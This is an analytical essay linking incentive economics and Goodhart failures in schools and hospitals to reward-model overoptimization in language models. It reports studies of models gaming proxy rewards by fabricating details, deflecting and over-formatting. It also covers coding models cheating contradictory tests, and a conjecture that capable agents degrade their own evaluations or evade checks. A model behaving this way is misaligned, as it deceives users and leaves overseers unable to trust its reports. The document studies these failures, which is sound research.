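Test publishers already estimate the ratio in the noise formula. They call it reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between students. But those differences can come from test-taking tricks as well as knowledge. If a teacher trains a class to pick the number with the largest exponent, the trick works every time the question appears, so the test can remain highly reliable while its scores become inflated.

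Jacob and Levitt's study of cheating in Chicago comes closer to measuring a tail. Suppose that cheating affects 4% of classes, the low end of their estimate, and that honest gains follow a bell curve. Suppose also that cheating adds three standard deviations to a class's gain, a size invented for illustration. The affected classes then make up 8% of the top half, 37% of the top tenth and 99% of the top hundredth. A district that gave prizes to the top 1% would give almost all of them to classes where cheating occurred, while one that used the same data only to identify the bottom half would do fairly well.

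*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a method for language models that is the counterpart of the Chicago district's 2002 retests. It compares proxy ranks with true quality across a fixed pool of answers to predict whether best-of-n will break down and at how many draws, which requires someone to label the answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) avoids the labels by estimating the shape of the proxy's upper tail for each prompt and adjusting how strongly to select, but the proxy's tail is only indirect evidence about its errors.

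Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications. Schools and hospitals could begin by retesting or auditing a random sample of cases at every score level, with extra cases at the top. Most audits of organizations check averages or follow up suspicions, so they don't measure the shape of the tail.

### When people invent new behavior

All these forecasts assume that the relationship between proxy and goal stays the same as pressure rises. Kentucky's results allow a rough check of that assumption. If the relationship had been fixed, gains on the state test should have carried over to NAEP in proportion to the correlation between the two tests. Fourth-grade reading scores rose steeply on the state test but not on NAEP, which would imply a correlation of about zero. The fourth-grade mathematics results would imply about 0.25. Neither value is believable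 for two tests of the same subject that followed the same frameworks. More likely, teachers changed what they taught.

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra bounty explains why earlier data can't help here. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus noise plus a third quantity, Y, that nobody has had a reason to change. While Y is constant, even a perfect record of the proxy's errors contains no trace of it. Once the proxy is rewarded, people discover Y and start to change it. For example, before English hospitals had a 12-hour limit on trolley waits, they had no reason to call a trolley in a hallway a bed, so no study of earlier waiting times could have revealed how much doing so would distort the figures.

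The assumption doesn't always fail so badly. Courty and Marschke found only weak signs of failure in job-training agencies. A forecaster would need to know in advance how badly the assumption will fail, and that depends on what people are able to change.

Algorithms can also change the relationship between a proxy and its goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. They chose among 100,000 versions of the system using a measure that underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version with the highest score, about 61,000, gave the user an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best version would have given about 56,500.

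A fixed reward model is a much easier case because it already assigns a score to every possible string of text, and training changes only how often the language model writes each one. This may be why Gao and colleagues' advance prediction for best-of-n succeeded. Human judges are less fixed, because a model that learns to persuade them changes which answers they approve.

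## Does the economics of incentives predict how effort is distorted?

Forecasts based on selection fail when people respond to a measure by changing what they do. Economists who study incentives model this response by listing the things a worker can do, how much effort each takes and how each affects pay, then calculating what the worker would choose. This method can forecast the response without data from after the incentive begins, but only if the list is correct.

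### Paying for part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who divides effort among several tasks for an employer who can measure only some of them well. One example is the American dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to drill what was on the test.

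Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills but not of higher-order thinking. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of basic teaching is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of basic and higher-order teaching, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, from the teacher's cost function, is the amount of higher-order teaching the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic teaching. So the bonus should equal the value of an extra unit of basic teaching minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. If the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable and each extra unit of one displaces a unit of the other, the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching one makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

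Paying no bonus makes sense only if people do some work without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point, and that on a fixed wage they will divide their effort as the employer asks. In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder stop taking care, so a fixed fee is best. This extreme result depends on assuming that an hour on either task tires the builder exactly the same amount.

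In George Baker's related 1992 theory, an imperfect measure leads people to work hard in the wrong circumstances. Baker later described performance measures by two properties in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the goal, and risk is the part of the measure that the worker can't control.

### What a misaligned measure costs

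A simple version of the theory quantifies distortion. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit it to the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through it for two tasks.

Let a be the list of a worker's efforts, one number per task. The goal is f·a, which means multiplying each effort by its value and adding the results. The proxy is g·a, where g lists how much each effort raises the measure. Effort costs the worker ½|a|², half the sum of the squared efforts, and the employer pays b for each point on the proxy. One more unit of effort on a task earns b times that task's entry in g and costs as much as the effort already there, so the worker stops at

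a = b g

The surplus is the value of the goal minus the cost of the effort:

b (f·g) − ½ b² |g|²

The surplus is largest when b = f·g / |g|², where it equals (f·g)² / (2|g|²). An employer who could choose the worker's effort directly would set a = f and get a surplus of ½|f|². The ratio of the first surplus to the second is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, so the employer loses a share of the achievable surplus equal to the squared sine of that angle. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives the squared cosine from an index that Baker had proposed.

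If two tasks are equally valuable but only one counts toward the measure, then f = (1,1) and g = (1,0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the best pay rate is 1. The worker puts one unit of effort into the measured task and none into the other. The surplus is ½, half of what it would be with one unit of effort in each task.

Swapping the two lists gives a measure that counts both a valuable activity and a worthless one, such as a test on which coaching tricks raise scores. The angle is still 45 degrees and half the surplus is still lost, but the best pay rate falls to ½ and the capture index is 0.5 instead of 0. The index was 0 before the swap, even though the worker neglected half the job, because every point on the proxy was a real point on the goal. When the goal and the proxy are in the same units, the index is one minus the best pay rate. It stays the same however much the employer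 pays, so this version of the theory, like the noise explanation, can't account for an index that rises during training.

The angle also explains why a high correlation between a measure and the goal can be misleading. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price may be closely correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings encourages them to ignore the long run. Distortion depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the goal.

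### A similar curve with a different cause

In the example with f = (1,1) and g = (1,0), paying more first raises the surplus and then lowers it:

| Pay rate (b) | Goal | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 4.50 | −1.50 |

The surplus is b − ½b², which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, a·d − b·d². But their gold reward eventually fell, whereas the goal in this table never does. The surplus falls only because the cost of effort eventually rises faster than the goal. This happens even with a perfect measure. If g is also (1,1), the surplus is 2b − b², which peaks at a pay rate of 1 although nothing is distorted. The similar formulas are therefore no evidence that schools and reward models fail in the same way.

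A closer comparison is to treat KL divergence as the cost of effort, since a KL penalty discourages a language model from changing much as the cost of effort discourages a worker from working harder. In the linear economic model, the goal rises in proportion to the square root of the cost. That matches the first term in Gao and colleagues' formula, a·d, but the model has no equivalent of the second term, which makes quality fall.

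### When tasks compete

Gibbons warns that the cost formula leaves out a potentially important case where more work on one task makes work on the other harder. Budde extends the formula to allow for this. The next table applies his version to the same f and g, with effort and surplus measured relative to their levels under a fixed wage.

| Effect of one extra unit of measured work on unmeasured work | Best pay rate | Share of surplus lost |
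|---|---|---|
| Adds half a unit | 1.5 | 25% |
| None | 1.0 | 50% |
| Displaces half a unit | 0.5 | 75% |
| Displaces a whole unit (limiting case) | 0 | 100% |

The last row is Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage. Every row has the same goal and the same measure, so comparing a test with a curriculum is not enough to work out the loss. One would also need to know how teaching one topic affects the teaching of others.

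Competition of this kind flattens the line that relates pay to the goal, but the line stays straight. It also stays straight with a harmful activity, if people start doing it at the lowest pay rate. Suppose cheating raises the measure as much as honest work does and takes the same effort, but each unit of cheating takes 2 points off the goal. The goal then falls as soon as the employer pays anything.

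The goal rises and then falls as pay increases if people need some minimum reward before they will cheat. Suppose the first unit of cheating carries a penalty of 0.5 in guilt or fear of discovery, and each further unit carries a larger one. Below a pay rate of 0.5, the worker is honest and the goal rises with pay. Above that, honest work and cheating grow together, and the goal falls from its peak of 0.5 to zero at a pay rate of 1. To predict the turning point in this invented case, we would have to know how strongly guilt and fear of discovery deter people from cheating.

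### A fixed amount of everything

The goal can also start to fall without any harmful activity if the agent has used up some limited resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that keeps improving a proxy that omits at least one thing people care about. Its example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only the first two. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

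The table follows one possible path, in which the two counted attributes are always equal to each other, and so are the two omitted ones. The starting values are invented, but the formulas come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

| Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
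| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Here true value rises and then falls, with no effort costs subtracted. Early on, the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for large gains in revenue and engagement. By the end, it gives up much more for almost no gain, and true value falls by nearly two points as the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or make the world bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have enough room to fall. In the example, the damage stops at 14.14 if no attribute can go below zero.

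The theorem gives no turning point because it describes only where the agent ends up, not how it gets there. It also assumes that the attributes compete. That is plausible for a summary of fixed length, where a sentence on one point leaves less room for the others, but less obvious for an answer's accuracy and politeness. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares tasks that make each other harder or easier with limits on which qualities a model's output can combine.

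The evidence from schools is mixed. A school day has a fixed number of hours, yet scores in unrewarded subjects rose in both Chicago and the Indian trial, so teachers may have put in extra effort.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies. The first is to require the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. This guarantees improvement over small changes, provided that the agent wastes nothing. If the agent can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of community well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once.

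The officials who revised JTPA's measures tried something like the second remedy, and their mistake over the cost measure shows how hard it is to carry out.

### An index for reward models

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, pointed out that designers of AI systems write incomplete reward functions for much the same reasons employers write incomplete contracts. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to make predictions from that parallel. (This paper is separate from the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues.) Wang and Huang argue that AI has an advantage over the workplace because developers can inspect a reward model to find out what raises its score.

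Wang and Huang describe an answer's quality along several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and give the language model a fixed budget of effort to divide among them. Dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, and if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives the model's behavior. Their distortion index is

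Dᵢ = λ(rᵢ/wᵢ) + (1 − λ)

for a measured dimension, and 1 − λ for an unmeasured one. According to their Corollary 1, a measured dimension gets more than its ideal effort whenever its index is above 1, and less whenever it is below 1.

A small example shows this is wrong. Suppose there are three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Let λ be 0.5, and let the reward weights on the two measured dimensions be 9 and 1.2. Because quality is the square root of effort, the model divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the indices.

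| Dimension | Reward weight | Index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 5.0 | 94.5% | 33.3% |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.6% | 33.3% |
| Third (unmeasured) | none | 0.5 | 0.9% | 33.3% |

The second dimension gets about a seventh of its ideal effort, although the corollary predicts that it will get too much. Because the budget is fixed, the effort a dimension gets depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards it compared with the others. The second dimension would need a reward weight of about 6.1 to get its ideal share. The corollary can also predict too little effort on a dimension that gets too much. With reward weights of 0.5 and 0.9, the second dimension has an index of 0.95 but gets 53% of the effort.

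Wang and Huang's main proposition, that unmeasured dimensions get too little effort, still holds in both examples. If the true weights are equal and effort is equally productive in every dimension, the index also correctly ranks the dimensions by how much effort they get. A developer could use the index to decide which qualities to check first, but not to predict which measured qualities the model will overdo.

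The index doesn't determine how severe the distortion is either, since that depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish. If quality in the first example grew with the fifth root of effort instead of the square root, the second dimension would get 12% of the effort, although none of the indices would change.

Calculating the index before deployment is also harder than Wang and Huang suggest. They propose getting the reward weights from the reward model's gradients or from experiments that alter its inputs, and the true weights from experts. But λ describes behavior, which they would estimate by comparing how the model acts with and without evaluation. Most reward models also respond unevenly to quality, so the weights change as answers change. Their formula for that case uses the weights at the point where optimization ends, which a developer doesn't know at the start. If a reward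 model is accurate on ordinary answers but wrong about unusual ones, weights measured on ordinary answers won't reveal the errors.

Wang and Huang say the index accounts for flattery and padded answers. Researchers had already documented both behaviors, so the index didn't predict either one. Padding also doesn't quite fit the model, which requires every dimension to have a positive true weight, because a designer who wants concise answers gives length a negative weight.

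Wang and Huang's model also can't reproduce the early rise in the reward-model curves. In their model, the language model always uses all its available effort, and its effort is ideal when λ is zero, so giving the evaluation any influence makes the result worse. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a bonus can make people work harder as well as divide their effort differently, but Wang and Huang keep only the second effect.

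A further testable prediction is that the same AI model should neglect unmeasured qualities more when it has more tools. Every pair of tools that an AI agent can combine may create a new way to go wrong, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every tool and every pair needs a check, ten tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks for ten tools and 10% for 100. This assumes every interaction is equally important, but a few may matter far more than the rest.

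*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, includes a "distortion index" that cites Wang and Huang but uses a different formula. It compares how well a set of test questions covers each quality with how well the set covers the best-covered quality. Neglected qualities get high values in the library's index but low values in Wang and Huang's. A successful forecast with one index would therefore provide little evidence about the other.

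### Gaming a measure or degrading it

So far the evaluation has stayed fixed, and only the agent's allocation of effort has changed. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its resources making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that an agent switches from the Goodhart regime to the Campbell regime when its capability passes a threshold.

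In this argument, a weak agent puts all its effort into the work, because it has little effort to give and the first bit spent on any quality does a lot of good. As the agent becomes more capable, extra effort on the work adds less and less, until the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. Beyond that point, a more capable agent might produce worse results for the designer, at least for a while.

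Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this. They would still have to show that the advantage of degrading the evaluation grows steadily with capability, which depends on how easy evaluations are to degrade. They also assume that evaluations don't get better at covering an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, which they consider plausible but open to dispute.

There is little evidence from organizations for a threshold. In Chicago, some teachers cheated in the same years that others drilled computation, and Jacob and Levitt didn't study whether abler teachers cheated more. At the Polish bank, managers who understood the plan better gamed it more, but they exploited its rules without tampering with the measurement. In the RLHF study, people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, which is consistent with a degraded evaluation. But the study compared models before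 and after training and didn't test for a level of capability at which the problem begins.

### What economists predicted in advance

Much of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite predates their paper. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where it was hard to measure individual sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The theory explains both patterns well, but Holmstrom and Milgrom developed it partly to explain why incentive pay is so rare.

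Economists' prediction that effort would move toward measured work came before the studies of Kentucky, Chicago, Kenya and the English hospitals. It was right in Chicago, where students gained less in school subjects that carried no stakes, and at the hospital that met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments. But Lindquist and Campbell had expected much the same without any mathematics. The prediction did less well in India, and in Kelman and Friedman's study of English emergency departments, which found no such shift. An economist can explain these exceptions by saying that work on one task helped with the others, but that only describes the results after the fact unless someone measures the connection between the tasks first.

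Three years before Safelite introduced piece rates, Holmstrom and Milgrom had argued that paying for quantity is safe only if the firm can check quality. Safelite could, so its piece rates also fit their argument.

Economists did best at predicting when people would game a pay plan. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 model, as Gibbons explains it, a worker chooses effort day by day while watching the results build up, so any plan in which pay doesn't rise in a straight line with results invites gaming. A 1985 study had already found such behavior in bonus plans with upper and lower limits, but Oyer's work on fiscal years, Courty and Marschke's on job-training agencies, and Larkin's on software sales came after the model. These predictions worked because researchers could read the pay rule and didn't have to estimate a goal.

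Incentive theory also predicts that employers will use less performance pay where luck matters more, because such pay makes workers' income depend partly on luck. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes this as the standard test of the theory and reports that research had not supported it. The prediction concerns which contracts employers choose, so its failure doesn't show that economists are wrong about how workers respond to those contracts.

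### What it would take to predict the size of the loss

The angle formula could produce a forecast for schools today. When a test covers some topics equally and ignores the rest, the share of surplus lost equals the share of topics ignored. For eighth-grade mathematics tests that cover 58% of topics in New York and 90% in Massachusetts, the formula predicts losses of 42% and 10%.

Those figures apply when every standard is equally valuable and equally hard to teach, and when teaching one neither helps nor hinders teaching the others. If the untested task in the two-task example instead takes four times as much effort as the tested one, the loss falls from 50% to 20%, because even an ideal worker would do little of it.

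They also assume that teachers care only about the score. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) shows why this assumption matters. If one activity is easy to measure and another is not, a firm may do best to appoint a manager who is biased toward the second and pay that manager strongly for the first. In the two-task example, suppose a worker would put one unit of effort into the unmeasured task for its own sake and earns a pay rate of 1 for the measured task. The worker then puts the ideal one unit of effort into each task, even though the angle is still 45 degrees.

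Researchers can learn what a test rewards from old test papers, but they would have to measure the other quantities by observing teachers. They could randomly vary the reward for one topic and record how much time teachers spent on every topic, including unrewarded ones. This would show how strongly teachers respond to rewards and which topics compete for their time, so researchers could predict the effect of a different set of rewards before introducing it. They still couldn't predict any trick that teachers discovered only under the new rewards.

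## Have predictions from economics been tested on reward models?

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the October 2026 study behind the capture index, Wang and colleagues tested predictions from the economics of regulation on 39 reward models, which they trained in 33 hours of processor time. Varying what schools reward and recording how teachers respond would take years, but a comparable experiment on a small language model takes less than a day.

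In their analogy, a language model is a firm and the proxy is its regulator. Any part of the score that the gold reward doesn't support is "rent", economists' word for income people gain by manipulating the rules instead of producing something useful.

They built the language models and proxies from three families of small open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. One language model from each family wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts. They ranked the answers by the gold reward, which averages the scores of a larger Qwen model and a larger Llama model, and this gave 111,515 training pairs. They trained every proxy on this shared pool, so none was trained more on its own family's answers than on the other families'.

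When trained on equal amounts of data, the Qwen proxy ranked 87% of unseen pairs correctly, against 80% for Llama and 79% for OLMo. Wang and colleagues removed this advantage by training a second Qwen proxy on only 3,000 pairs, though proxies with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. They ran best-of-n on all nine pairings of language model and proxy. For reinforcement learning, they used only the four pairings of Qwen and Llama, with three runs of 600 steps each.

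### What each reward model paid for

Economists expect a firm to invest in whatever its regulator rewards. If the same holds for language models, training against two reward models that favor different features should produce different behavior, whereas a general bias shared by reward models, such as one toward long answers, should produce much the same behavior with either.

Wang and colleagues deleted one feature at a time from finished answers and rescored them to find out which features each proxy rewarded. Formatting, such as headers and bullet points, accounted for 35% of the unearned gain when a Qwen language model was trained against the Qwen proxy. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of outside resources for about 5%.

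They also asked the models 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". To answer the second kind honestly, a model has to say that it can't verify the item.

| Language model | Proxy | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 10% | 83% |
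| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could verify facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confidently stated details, and the language models trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent, so the language models trained against it deflected, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. Deflection was the larger change, because both language models already invented details in most cases before training.

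The results for flattery are better evidence for the economic prediction. When a user suggested a wrong answer, agreeing got about the same proxy score as not agreeing, but a much lower gold reward. The proxies therefore greatly overvalued agreement, yet the models agreed about as often after training as before. If training exploited every gap between proxy and goal, flattery should have increased. The economic theory predicts no change, because agreeing did not raise the score on either proxy.

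The prediction was only that behavior would follow the proxy's scores. Nobody forecast that one proxy would lead to invention and the other to deflection, and a forecast based on scores at the start of training would have been wrong in one of the four pairings. On the untrained Llama model's answers, the Llama proxy scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, but training cut invention from 95% to 30%. Deflection may have scored even higher than invention. Wang and colleagues added the label that separates deflection from wrong answers only after seeing the first results. The features they could delete, together with length, account for at most half of the unearned gain.

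Economists distinguish rent, which may only transfer income, from "deadweight loss", the value that rent-seeking destroys. In these runs the loss was small, since quality levelled off and the gold reward finished at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues had looked for a decline first in best-of-n with up to 256 draws, then in a short reinforcement learning trial, before they settled on 600 steps. By the end, the language models had moved between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points, so the plateau wasn't due to a lack of change in the models.

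Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. The slightly larger fall they saw with a looser penalty fits that explanation, but it comes from a single exploratory run.

### Are related reward models easier to exploit?

Economists disagree about whether regulators who come from an industry serve its interests or are just better informed about it. By analogy, a proxy reward model built on the same base model as the language model it scores could be easier or harder to exploit.

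In best-of-n sampling, proxies scored answers from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, compared with proxies from other families. But this bias was already present with a single draw and hardly changed with 256, so stronger selection did not exploit it further.

Reinforcement learning could in principle have done more damage, because the language model changes in response to the proxy. Wang and colleagues compared capture indices after each language model had moved 4 nats:

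| Language model | Qwen proxy | Llama proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Llama | 0.45 | 0.17 |

A negative index means the gold reward rose more than the proxy. With either language model, the index is 0.28 higher under the Qwen proxy than under the Llama proxy. If a language model's being related to the proxy made exploitation easier or harder, that difference would depend on which language model was being trained, and it doesn't. The estimated effect of being related is 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10.

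So neither prediction succeeded, although the interval includes effects large enough to matter in practice. Best-of-n gave more precise estimates. At 4 nats, they slightly supported the view that related regulators are better informed, but some other best-of-n comparisons gave results in the opposite direction.

Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lucas Pinto in which AI monitors were better at detecting attacks from the model family they had been calibrated on. In Wang and colleagues' own work, the proxies had all seen the same mixture of answers. Together, these results suggest that experience with a model family's output is more useful than a shared origin.

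The amount of training data mattered far more than kinship. In best-of-n sampling with 64 draws, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. If training data corresponds to a regulator's competence and kinship to its background, competence mattered more. This result is sensible but only weakly supports the economics, because Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization.

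### Frequent checks or heavy fines?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modeled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment. In his model, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 should deter an offender who doesn't mind risk as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

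Wang and colleagues tested this by checking some answers during training. Unchecked answers received their proxy score, while checked answers received their gold reward, minus a penalty if the proxy score exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance. For an answer 0.4 points over the tolerance, the penalty would be 20 points if 2% of answers were checked and 2 points if 20% were, so the average loss would be 0.4 points in both cases.

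The gold reward was now part of the training, so it could no longer be a neutral measure. Instead, two separate judge models compared the final answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

| Share of answers checked | Fine per point | Preferred to starting model | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
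| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Among the three conditions with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in checking, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Under the rule Wang and colleagues set in advance, this counts as evidence that the certainty of a fine matters more than its severity. Rare, heavy fines halved the capture index but hardly improved the answers. They mostly held down the proxy score, so a lower index does not always mean better answers.

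The result may have little to do with deterrence. Each training step used 512 answers. With 2% checked, about ten were checked, and at first only about one of those exceeded the tolerance, so the whole penalty fell on one answer. With 20% checked, about ten answers exceeded the tolerance and shared the penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few heavily fined answers dominated the updates when checks were rare. Becker assumes that offenders know the odds of being caught and respond to them, but the language model was never given the odds, and its training algorithm had to learn from a very erratic signal. Repeating the experiment with a cap on extreme signals would help to show whether deterrence or the erratic signal explains the result.

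There is a second rival explanation, because the three conditions differ in more than certainty. If an answer has an unearned score of u and the chance of a check is p, its average reward is

proxy score − p × u − (u above the tolerance)

The last term, the expected fine, is the same in all three conditions. But the middle term is ten times as large at 20% as at 2%, because more answers receive their gold reward instead of the proxy score.

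In the two rows without fines, checking raised the win rate by 1.4 points when it covered 5% of answers and by 9.1 points when it covered all of them. If extra checks bring diminishing returns, checking 20% of answers should raise the win rate by roughly 2.6 to 5.6 points. The total gain in the 20% condition was 4.8 points, so the additional gold reward could explain anywhere from about half of it to all of it.

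Wang and colleagues credit the fines for the gains because checking alone explained only a third of the gain at 5%. But they didn't run that comparison at 20%, and the results at 5% varied the most between runs.

They also tried targeted checks, which examined any answer that the proxy scored much higher than a proxy from another family did. Each targeted check improved the answers about as much as a random one, but the share of answers checked rose from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the two proxies disagreed more. The evidence that models learned to stay just below the threshold for a targeted check was weak. The share of answers just below it was 3.6 percentage points higher than with random checks, with an interval that included zero.

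The language models and proxies that Wang and colleagues trained had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their small size matters most for this last result, since a more capable model might become much better at avoiding a predictable check. Wang and colleagues found some support for their formatting result in larger models. In three public series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became more common at the stage where developers trained the models on preferences. That comparison doesn't test kinship or fines.

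*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested predictions from criminology by changing the instructions given to finished models, which is different from training models with checks. Five models worked on coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so they could pass every test only by cheating. Two never cheated, while the other three cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change had no significant effect after correction for multiple testing, and neither did adding pressure. In a later run, adding one sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from unclear priorities, which neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment would fix.

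### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

In the rent-seeking experiments, researchers measured prices and behavior but didn't calculate beforehand how much each behavior would change. A month later, the same four researchers and a fifth tried to calculate in advance how a language model's behavior will change when its developers alter the reward model partway through training (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*). They used the same Qwen models, so this is not an independent replication.

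One of their forecasts comes from the theory of supply. When the price of a product rises, a firm makes more of it, and also more of whatever it tends to produce alongside that product. Here the products are features of an answer, such as headers, and a feature's price is the average drop in the answer's score when someone deletes only that feature. The price forecast therefore combines the change in each feature's price with a measure of how the features vary together across answers to the same prompt.

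The other forecast uses the covariance, across answers from the current language model, between each feature and the change in score from the old reward model to the new one. It doesn't need prices. Suppose a model gives two equally likely answers to a prompt, one with ten bullet points and one with none. The new reward model raises the first answer's score by 0.4 and leaves the second's unchanged. The covariance is 1, so bullet points should increase. If a training step multiplies each answer's probability by e^(0.1 × change in score) and rescales, the first answer's share rises from 50% to about 51%, and the average number of bullet points rises from 5 to about 5.1. That increase is about 0.1 times the covariance. If the new reward model raised both scores by 0.4, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay at 5.

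The covariance formula appears in the theory of supply and in evolutionary biology, where it describes how selection changes the average of a trait. The two forecasts agree only if the reward model values each feature separately and adds up the values. The proxy here didn't do this. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49 rather than 0.20.

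To test the forecasts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made eight versions of the proxy with altered prices and a control version with the old ones. They took six language models already trained for 600 steps and trained each for 200 more against every version, for a total of 54 runs. They recorded all the forecasts before starting.

The researchers excluded two of the eight versions from the main analysis, as their plan required, because many answers under those versions ran to the length limit. The other six gave 24 changes to forecast, four features for each version. For 20 of these, the forecast direction was the same for all six language models, and both methods predicted all 20 directions correctly. The covariance forecast was better at predicting size, explaining 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the price forecast. Nearly all of the difference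 came from length, for which the covariance forecast explained 84% and the price forecast 7%. A reward model with a higher price for headers also gave higher rewards to the long answers that tend to contain them, an effect that deleting a header doesn't reveal.

The 82% is only partly a forecast, because the researchers fitted one coefficient per feature to the results. In a harder test, they kept those coefficients and replaced the proxy with three reward models trained on more data. The covariance forecast got the direction right in all seven cases where it was consistent, and explained 66% of the changes. This is a strict prediction of where effort will go and roughly how much, which no organizational study has made with numbers set beforehand.

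The same method can use unearned score in place of a feature, if a gold reward is available to score the sampled answers, but its forecasts of the damage were less reliable. After 20 to 30 steps, it ranked the six altered versions almost perfectly by how much they raised the unearned score, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so a developer who chose the version with the best forecast would probably have ended up with one of the worst. The ranking also reversed when the researchers repeated the experiment with equalized reward scales, and again with a different training algorithm. It did not reverse for the three better-trained reward models.

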